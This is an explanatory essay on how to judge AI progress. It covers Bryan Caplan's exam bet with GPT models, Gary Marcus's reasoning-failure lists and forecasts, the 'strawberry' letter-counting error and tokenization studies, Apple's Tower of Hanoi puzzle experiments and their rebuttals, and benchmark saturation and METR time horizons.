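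Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, drew almost the opposite conclusion because he looked at the change in performance, while Caplan looked at its level. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalled that ten years earlier a computer usually couldn't give even a coherent answer to an economics question, so he saw a D as a sign of rapid progress.

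Caplan and Barnett bet $500 on terms Caplan set out in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A-minus on at least five. He paid in advance, and can appeal to another economist if a question or a mark seems unfair. Caplan justified his side with a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.

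OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A reader gave it the same midterm, and Caplan graded its answers at 73, an A that would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. Barnett had separately run the exam and given GPT-4 a 66, also an A.

Caplan first suspected contamination, because he had posted the questions with his model answers. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data. As a better check, he also gave it the midterm from a new course, for which he had written no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, when an A required 50, and beat every student. Caplan called the result "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published on 3 April 2023.

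The new exam makes memorised answers a very unlikely explanation. It is still one exam by one teacher, who knew he was marking an AI. Differences in marking are unlikely to explain the gain from 31 to 73, because Caplan's and Barnett's totals for GPT-4 were only seven points apart. The bet runs until 2029, so Caplan has not formally lost, but in March 2023 he put his chance of winning at only 10–15%.

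### The case that the weakness lasts

Marcus's best reply is that Alexander should have counted kinds of error, because the same kinds return even when companies or larger datasets fix individual errors. Marcus and Davis had sorted their examples into kinds such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and Marcus had described similar weaknesses before GPT-2 existed. In his view, new failures of the same kinds show that the models still lack a reliable internal model of the world.

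In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 much better at some reasoning problems. On his first try, Davis found a question that GPT-3 still got wrong with this prompt. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 answered that someone must bury the cow and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the answer was nine months.

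Caplan's exams contain a similar case. One basic supply-and-demand question asked whether mechanics' wages must rise if the government starts to license them and the quality of their work stays the same. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics. ChatGPT said no and scored 0 out of 10. GPT-4 raised the overall exam grade from a D to an A, but it also answered no to this question in separate runs by Caplan, who gave it 3, and Barnett, who gave it 2. On another question, about why a selfish person would stay in education, GPT-4 answered "false" in one run and "true" in the other.

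This is good evidence of a lasting problem with reliability, which Alexander did not dispute. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus acknowledged that there might be fewer absurd mistakes per attempt, but the bet would not have measured that.

They did disagree about whether such failures show that something is missing from the models. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, imagined a complete test of reasoning on which GPT-2 gets 20% and GPT-3 gets 40%. Those scores don't rule out a later model getting 100%. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody would conclude the child lacked the capacity to reason, because children get better at it as they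 grow up. One child is too small a sample to generalize from, and a child's development may be a poor guide to a language model's. But the example does show that a weak ability can produce the same list of mistakes as a missing one.

Failure rates on new variants of the prompts, measured over several generations of models, would help to distinguish a missing ability from a weak but growing one. The rate should level off well above zero if the ability is missing and keep falling if it is growing. Davis's rerun was a start, but it compared only two versions of one model and reused published prompts.

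Alexander then offered five forecasts with probabilities, and Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, took up two of them as bets. Both concern whether human-level AI will require a fundamentally new approach, which Marcus considered 90% likely and Alexander 60%. Neither bet has a deadline, so they can't be settled until such a system exists and people agree on how it works. A third forecast would have tested the lists much better. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. Marcus declined that bet because he thought the phrase "deep learning based" was too vague to exclude anything serious.

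### Marcus's dated predictions

In December 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus also predicted in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* that the model would solve many specific items from earlier tests but still reason unreliably, make stupid errors and state falsehoods fluently. The prediction held, and Caplan's exams illustrate both the solved items and the remaining errors. Marcus later reissued the list of predictions for GPT-5, changing little more than the model's name.

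Marcus made 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and counted 16 of them as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Several were very safe, such as his predictions in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that copyright lawsuits would continue and that reasoning mistakes would "continue to haunt generative AI". The prediction about reasoning mistakes would be true whether models made 5% or 90% fewer of them that year, so its success is almost no evidence about the pace of progress.

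A more informative prediction was that no single system would do more than four of ten tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Taylor agreed that this prediction held, judging that AI could perhaps do the reading-comprehension task but not any four. Taylor also found that most of the bolder forecasts of progress for 2025 had failed. The tasks come from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. The 2025 result doesn't settle the bet, because AI has two more years to improve.

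Marcus's forecasts about money and society have a weaker record. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, but it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. "I was flat out wrong about investors," Marcus wrote. He also said that he had overstated his forecast of widespread disillusionment in 2024, and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025. By the end of that year he was calling 2025 the peak of the bubble, but he allowed that valuations might rise further before falling.

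Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?*, published in November, that the bubble seemed to have popped, noting that the share price of the software company Oracle had fallen about 61% since September 2025. Share prices can fall because of high costs or strong competition, so this is weak evidence about what the models can do. Three days earlier, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) had repeated that language models are unreliable. He acknowledged an argument that they are improving, but added that they may not be improving fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing.

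## Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, leading chatbots often answered "two" instead of three when people asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected examples from late August. One person had posted the wrong answer as "the screenshot I show everyone who tells me they're using AI for anything". The novelist John Scalzi complained that you could argue a chatbot into the right answer, ask again in the same conversation, and get the wrong one. One commenter concluded that language models are exactly as intelligent as Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

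### From letters to token numbers

A child can count the r's by looking at the letters, but a language model does not receive letters. The text goes through three steps first:

1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the usual method, byte-pair encoding, picks these chunks by how frequently they occur.
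2. The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
3. The model looks up a list of values that it learned for that token during training, and calculates with those values.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives each piece as a number that doesn't show its spelling. To count the r's, it must have learned that "st" contains none, "raw" one and "berry" two, and must then add the counts. When a space comes before the word, as in most sentences, GPT-4o receives the whole word as a single token, number 101830, and must have learned that this token contains three r's.

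Models have to learn the same spelling many times. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, listed 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and found that GPT-4 uses 22 different tokens to cover them. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, in *The Strawberry Problem*, trained models on 19 artificial letter tasks and found that the ability to do them appears suddenly and only late in training. Companies accept this drawback because splitting text into single letters would make it several times longer, and so more expensive to process.

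### What the letter-counting tests found

GPT-4o could usually count r's. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that the model miscounted the r's in 15.25% of 7,790 randomly chosen English words. The error rate was 12.98% for the letter a and 11.77% for m. Extra training on the task cut the error rate for r to 0.74%.

"Strawberry" was an unusually hard case. Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words, and even the best, GPT-4o, made at least one mistake in 17% of them. The models usually gave the right count for letters that appear once, and they rarely reported letters that weren't there. Most of their errors came from letters that appear more than once, which they tended to undercount. Models were therefore more likely to fail on a word with three r's than on most words, which made it a poor guide to how often they failed overall.

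Fu and colleagues doubt that tokens are the main problem. Models made errors about as often when a double letter fell inside one token as when it was split across two, and a word's token count predicted errors much less well than its number of repeated letters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because a model receives tokens rather than letters whether a word is one token or three.

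Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested three popular explanations directly, using nine models and 500 random words.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens hide the letters | Feed the word to the model one letter at a time | No clear improvement |
| Models have seen too little text broken into letters | Ask whether a film review is positive, with the review broken into letters | Only slightly less accurate than with normal text |
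| The architecture can't keep track of many different letters | Vary the number of different letters while keeping word length fixed | No clear effect, though accuracy fell in words longer than about ten letters |

Xu and Ma rejected all three explanations. Their first test does refute the simplest version of the token explanation, that a model would count correctly if it received individual letters. But the models had been trained on ordinary tokens, and a model trained on letters from the start might behave differently. Uzan and Pinter (2025) also object in *CharBench* that splitting words into letters gives a model input unlike anything it was trained on.

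Rabe and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, but giving one model in each pair the spelling of every token as part of its input. In the largest pair, this raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. On "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the other answered three. This is good evidence that hidden spelling causes some of the errors. It can't be the only cause, because the model given the spelling still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong.

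Tokens seem to matter more when the task depends on where a letter is. Uzan and Pinter gave seven models questions about more than 10,000 words. The number of tokens had almost no relation to errors in counting a letter, but the models were worse at locating a letter inside a long token. GPT-4o counted letters correctly 89% of the time and located them correctly about 64% of the time.

Small models can also fail to use information they have. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to answer in a single step and did little better than guessing. The correct count could often be read from the models' internal activity, but the last layers lowered its probability in favour of a wrong answer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that across 16 models, the part of the letter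 information that responds to the question grows with model size. Models learn a lot about spelling indirectly but often fail to use it when they have to answer at once, so it is too simple to say that they can't see letters.

### Spelling first, then counting

Xu and Ma found that the most reliable remedy was to have the model reason before answering. GPT-4o counted 82.4% of letters correctly when asked plainly and close to 100% when it worked step by step. In one example, Llama 3, a much smaller model, answered that "confusable" has two a's. When told to reason, it spelled out c-o-n-f-u-s-a-b-l-e and found one.

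When a model spells out the word, each letter becomes part of the text it reads before its next step. It can then go through the letters one by one instead of producing a total all at once. Xu and Ma found that supplying separate letters did not help by itself, so going through them in order is probably more important.

Other remedies worked less well. Extra training on letter counting raised Llama 3's score from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Rewording the question had inconsistent effects across models, although one rewording raised GPT-4o's score from 82.4% to 93.4%.

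In September 2024, about two weeks after the Language Log post, OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview, which does this without being told to. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that it answered the strawberry question correctly after about 22 seconds. The primer also repeats a common story that OpenAI intentionally code-named the model "Strawberry". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has denied that the name came from the question. He wrote, "We just chose a random word," and called the match a complete coincidence as far as the company knew.

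Reasoning makes errors rarer, but a long count still gives a model many chances to make one. A model that miscounts one letter in 200 would get through a ten-letter word without error 95% of the time, but through a 300-letter paragraph only 22% of the time. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count one character in short paragraphs, with five attempts at each. The full version of o1 succeeded on all of them and GPT-4o on 15%. DeepSeek's R1 succeeded on only 5%, although it is also a reasoning model.

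A short program avoids the problem because it works on the letters themselves. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming were poor at counting letters when they answered directly, but solved the same tasks when asked to write Python code. A chatbot with a code tool therefore only needs to call the tool for such questions.

### New words for newer models

Once the question became famous, a correct answer was weak evidence that a model could count letters. In Uzan and Pinter's tests, counting a given letter was by far the easiest of four tasks, and they suspect that companies had tailored fixes to it after the 2024 publicity. A user on Google's developer forum tried misspelling the word with four r's, asking *How many rs in strawberrry*, and the Gemini 2.0 models answered three. One of them corrected the spelling in its reply without noting the change. Memorising the answer would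 explain these replies, but so might reading the word as a typing error.

In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, but that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could still get slight variants wrong. The researchers needed only a few attempts to find examples. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that "at long last" it could count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three. One user got the answer "one", and TechRadar got "two" from GPT-5.5 (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s …’ test*, 2026). "Blueberry" had caused similar embarrassment when GPT-5 launched in August 2025.

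These hand-picked examples prove that errors survived into 2026, but they can't give an error rate. The best recent evidence on the rate comes from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models. When asked how many letters a string has, three sizes of the same model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, were right 70%, 88% and 96% of the time. The ability therefore improves with size, as one would expect if the skill were weak rather than missing.

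Their results also give the token explanation more support than Fu and colleagues or Xu and Ma did. Without reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Some of that fall must come from length, since longer words take more tokens. But the researchers also tested random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers split into smaller pieces, so less of the spelling is hidden. The two kinds of input gave similar results in most comparisons, but the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that showed a clear difference.

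Reasoning raised accuracy on the longest English words from 46% to 75%, but it lowered one model's score at recognising palindromes from 95% to 89%. The best model scored 6.75% on the hardest task, which was copying out the characters between two given positions in a long document. Larni and colleagues did not test the largest models or any closed ones, so their figures probably understate what frontier models could do in late 2026.

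### What the error said about other abilities

The screenshots showed a real limit that affects more than spelling puzzles. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on exact characters, such as reading a table or finding a route on a map drawn in text. Large reasoning models made fewer errors but had to write many more tokens, and smaller models did poorly. Anyone who uses a model for such work has good reason to check its output or have it write code for the task.

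Images can cause similar trouble, because models receive them in patches instead of pixels. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* describes a grid puzzle that Claude failed when given screenshots but solved when given the grid as text with one token per square. According to the post, developers have also largely fixed a related problem in arithmetic by setting sensible rules for how tokenizers split numbers. In these cases, changing the input removed a failure that looked like an inability to reason.

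People who conclude from a model's spelling mistakes that it is generally stupid are judging it as they would a person. Xu and Ma's results allow a rough check of whether models that are bad at spelling are also bad at mathematics, because they include scores on a standard set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek V2 counted only 27% of letters correctly but solved 71% of the mathematics problems, while Gemma 1 counted 41% correctly and solved 39%. Across the eight open models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, so spelling was almost no guide to mathematical ability. Eight models is a small sample, however, and GPT-4o was the best at both tasks.

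The error was also no guide to the results that followed. In September 2024, when the strawberry screenshots were only weeks old, OpenAI reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad.

The question did not even track progress in letter counting. On Uzan and Pinter's test words, GPT-3.5 miscounted letters 21% of the time and its successor GPT-4o 11%, so the error rate roughly halved. But a commenter on Language Log got the answer "one" for "strawberry" from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o usually answered "two", so someone who tested each new model with only that word would have recorded two failures and no improvement.

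## Apple's puzzle experiments of June 2025

Users found the strawberry error by chance, but in June 2025 six researchers at Apple looked for failures systematically, using puzzles that they could make larger one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to almost zero once the puzzles were large enough. The result spread widely. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, the blogger thezvi quotes a post with 12 million views announcing that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all".

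### Four puzzles and three ranges of difficulty

The researchers chose puzzles because they could control the difficulty exactly and because the risk of contamination was lower than with published mathematics tests. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. For each model, they analysed 25 answers at each puzzle size. A simulator replayed every list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

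| Puzzle | Task | Size at which accuracy had collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
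| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | About 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored almost zero, so reasoning only raised the puzzle size at which the models failed.

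The models' reasoning at first got longer as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse it began to shorten, although the models were mostly far below their output limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how much reasoning can help.

The researchers also put a solution procedure into the prompt for two of the puzzles, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the moves rather than finding the method. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the procedure was a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so it did not tell the model which move to make next.

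### How long a Tower of Hanoi solution is

To move a tower of n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

The table assumes that a model needs 10 tokens to write each move, the figure used in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple's paper. The last two columns give the chance of a perfect solution if the model gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

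| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect solution at 99% a move | Perfect solution at 99.9% a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens. In this format, that is enough to solve a tower of 12 disks but not a taller one, even if a model uses no tokens for reasoning.

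Apple's results do not fit a small, constant error rate per move, although the table also shows that such a rate can look like a sudden collapse. Going from seven disks to eight roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate should roughly square the success rate. A model that solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles should then solve about 64% of eight-disk ones. Marcus writes in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved somewhat less than 80% with seven disks and almost none with eight. Claude could often make all 127 moves of the seven-disk solution, but with eight disks its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, so its individual moves must have become less reliable when the disk was added.

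### The objections and Apple's answers

Lawsen published a reply within days and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that the models hit limits on length rather than on reasoning. One model, for example, described the pattern of moves and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also found that Apple had mistakenly included River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which is too few to get six or more pairs across. A model that correctly recognised that a puzzle had no solution would still have scored zero on it.

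Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models wrote correct programs in under 5,000. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Programs for this puzzle are also common on the web, so a model could have reproduced one from memory. The test still shows that the models could write the method as a working program.

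In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main finding still holds without them. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens, and accuracy on River Crossing mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. They also ran R1 at temperature zero to check whether random word choice caused the errors. R1 did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18% at normal settings.

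Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the output limit, and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. An X user whom thezvi quotes reran Apple's Hanoi prompts and saw something similar. Above about 7 disks, Claude stated the procedure and wrote out moves without reasoning about each one. At around 9 to 11 disks, models began declining to write the full list. This behavior could explain why the reasoning got shorter. Apple's simulator also found wrong moves, and skipping the reasoning seems to explain those better than stopping early, which would leave an unfinished list.

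The researchers answer the objection that the models should have had tools by saying that a teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands it. That is a good reason to ban tools when testing what a model can do by itself. Someone forecasting what AI systems will be able to do at work also needs the result with tools, because people will use them that way.

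### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the output-limit explanation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, and often looped through legal moves without making progress. The success rates are rough because there were only ten trials at each size, but the failure at eight disks is strong evidence that output limits were not the whole problem.

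Their River Crossing results were the opposite. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. But Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for the three-pair puzzle. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings solve the puzzle.

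Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named some of the words, and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one answer. If Claude did stop reasoning about each move on taller towers, as the X user observed, one would expect its accuracy to drop sharply.

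In the same experiment, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the history of a conversation, which made standard models more likely to get the next total wrong. Larger standard models were just as susceptible, but the reasoning models tested were not affected.

A system can also prevent errors from accumulating by checking each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It splits the task into single moves and has several model calls vote on each one. If each call got 1% of moves wrong, independently of the others, a single series of calls would make about 10,000 errors. A majority vote of seven calls on each move would reduce the expected number to about 0.4, giving a 70% chance of no errors. The system was built for one kind of task, with a known method, and its success does not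 show that a single model could do the same unaided.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with nine puzzles and models newer than those Apple tested, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and fell rapidly, often abruptly, on larger ones, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

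Their interpretation is less convincing. They argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula behind the table above, in which the chance of success is the accuracy per move raised to the power of the number of moves. Under that formula, success falls steeply for any system that makes occasional mistakes, however it chooses its moves.

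### What people concluded about progress

Many readers judged the future of AI by the puzzle results. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025) described doubts about the race to match human intelligence in its subheading. Molloy's *‘Complete collapse’* (2025) told readers in its headline that "your job is probably safe – for now". Christopher Mims, who had argued in a 2024 column that progress was slowing, used Apple's paper to argue against talk of superintelligence in a Wall Street Journal column that Mind Matters quoted.

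Marcus wrote that if these systems couldn't solve a puzzle that AI had solved in 1957, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching human-level general intelligence "seem truly remote". He also wrote a Guardian column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. A patient child can learn the Tower of Hanoi, but the models Apple tested failed at the eight-disk version, which requires writing out 255 moves without a mistake. Marcus acknowledged that many adults fail with eight disks too, but replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that AI should combine that reliability with human adaptability.

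That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to trust a model with a long procedure, and the experiment is useful for that purpose. In early 2025, leading reasoning models working without tools could go wrong after a few dozen steps of a method they could state correctly. A model that succeeded with four or five disks could still fail with eight.

"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes more broadly that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", although its limitations section describes the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. For this reason, thezvi blames the paper's presentation for the headlines. Iman Mirzadeh, one of its lead authors, told Marcus that the models' process, as seen in their written reasoning, "is not logical and intelligent". He said the team was not arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits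 and humans don't.

Neither version of the claim shows that progress was slowing. Apple tested models released within a few months of each other, so the results describe roughly one point in time. The closest thing to a comparison over time is between standard models and reasoning models, which used a newer technique and did better on medium-sized puzzles.

A collapse at some puzzle size, like a viral failure, is almost certain to occur whether or not models are improving. The size at which it occurs is more informative, but counting disks in the Tower of Hanoi makes improvement look small. A model that gets 99% of moves right has about an even chance of solving six disks. If it gets 99.9% right, a tenfold cut in errors, it has a similar chance of solving only nine disks, even though that solution is eight times as long.

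Sinha and colleagues directly measured how many steps a model could carry out in one answer. In their addition task, DeepSeek's R1, one of the models in Apple's study, managed just over 100 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Adding numbers is easier than tracking disks, because a model can add them in any order, and the models come from different companies, so these figures do not give a rate of progress. But they show that the best models were getting much better at long procedures in the same year that headlines reported a collapse.

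## Benchmarks that fill up and the measurement of task time horizons

Counting disks in the Tower of Hanoi makes a tenfold cut in errors look like a small gain, and percentage scores do the same near the top of their range. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Its scores then barely move, even if the models keep improving. Someone who follows one famous test will see what looks like a plateau, and a viral failure in the same month will seem to confirm it.

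### Why steady progress looks flat near 100%

A simple formula reproduces the effect. Let C be a model's capability and D a benchmark's difficulty, in the same arbitrary units:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right, and each further unit of capability multiplies its odds of a right answer by e, a constant of about 2.72. In the table, each new model is one unit more capable than the last.

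| Model | C − D | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

The models improve in equal steps throughout the table, and the last step cuts the errors from 47 in a thousand answers to 18. But someone who started watching at the fifth model would see gains of 15, 7 and 3 points, and might well forecast a halt. In the middle of the table, the same pace looks like a breakthrough because the score jumps from 27% to 73% in two steps.

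Saturation also makes rival models look alike. Two models one unit apart differ by 23 points in the middle of the range but by only 3 at the top. Christopher Mims argued in 2024 that the best models were converging on similar scores, but saturation could have produced some of that convergence. Giving the same models a harder test would show how much.

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the set. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

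By the formula, going from 5% to 97.6% takes six to seven units of capability, which works out to about one unit every two months. This is only a rough guide, because Epoch had revised the problems and real scores don't climb so smoothly. If that pace continued, the two months after September would add about 1.5 points, compared with 23 for two months in the middle of the range, so an accurate graph of Tier 4 scores in late 2026 would be almost flat.

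GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, filled up more slowly. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25%. In Epoch AI's results, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, near the bottom of the usable range, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025, near the top.

A flat line near 100% is therefore almost no evidence of a stall, unlike a flat line at 50% through several generations of models.

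### Putting old and new tests on one scale

A harder benchmark restores the room for improvement but interrupts the series of scores over time. If one year's best model gets 98% on the old test and the next year's gets 88% on a new one, the two scores can't be compared directly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, use models that took more than one test to link the benchmarks, and estimate model capability and benchmark difficulty together on a single scale.

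Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 5% |
| B | 98% | 50% |
| C | Not tested | 88% |

By the formula, A is one unit above the old test's difficulty and three units below the new test's, so the new test is four units harder. B's scores give the same difference. C took only the new test and is two units above its difficulty, so it is six units above the old test's. B is therefore three units ahead of A, and C is two units ahead of B. On the old test, C would have scored 99.8%, less than two points above B, so the second advance would have been almost invisible.

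Real scores are never this consistent, so the method finds the values that best fit all of them. It also accounts for scores rising more steeply with capability on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index still depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve. Scores alone show only that one model did better than another, and a differently shaped curve would widen some gaps between models and narrow others. Claims that the pace of progress has doubled or halved are therefore less secure than claims that progress has continued.

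An index also can't measure abilities that its benchmarks leave out. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, and a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch saw no comparable speed-up on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models had no external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

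### From passes and failures to hours of work

Index points have no everyday meaning. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses capability in hours of human work instead, and published its first results in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can mark as right or wrong.
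2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
3. A model with tools for running code attempts each task several times. Human reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

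METR gives the curve in a note on its modelling:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the saturation formula with the logarithm of the horizon substituted for capability and the logarithm of task length for difficulty. Because of the logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

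Take a model with a horizon of 120 minutes, and suppose that each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by 2.72.

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 88% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
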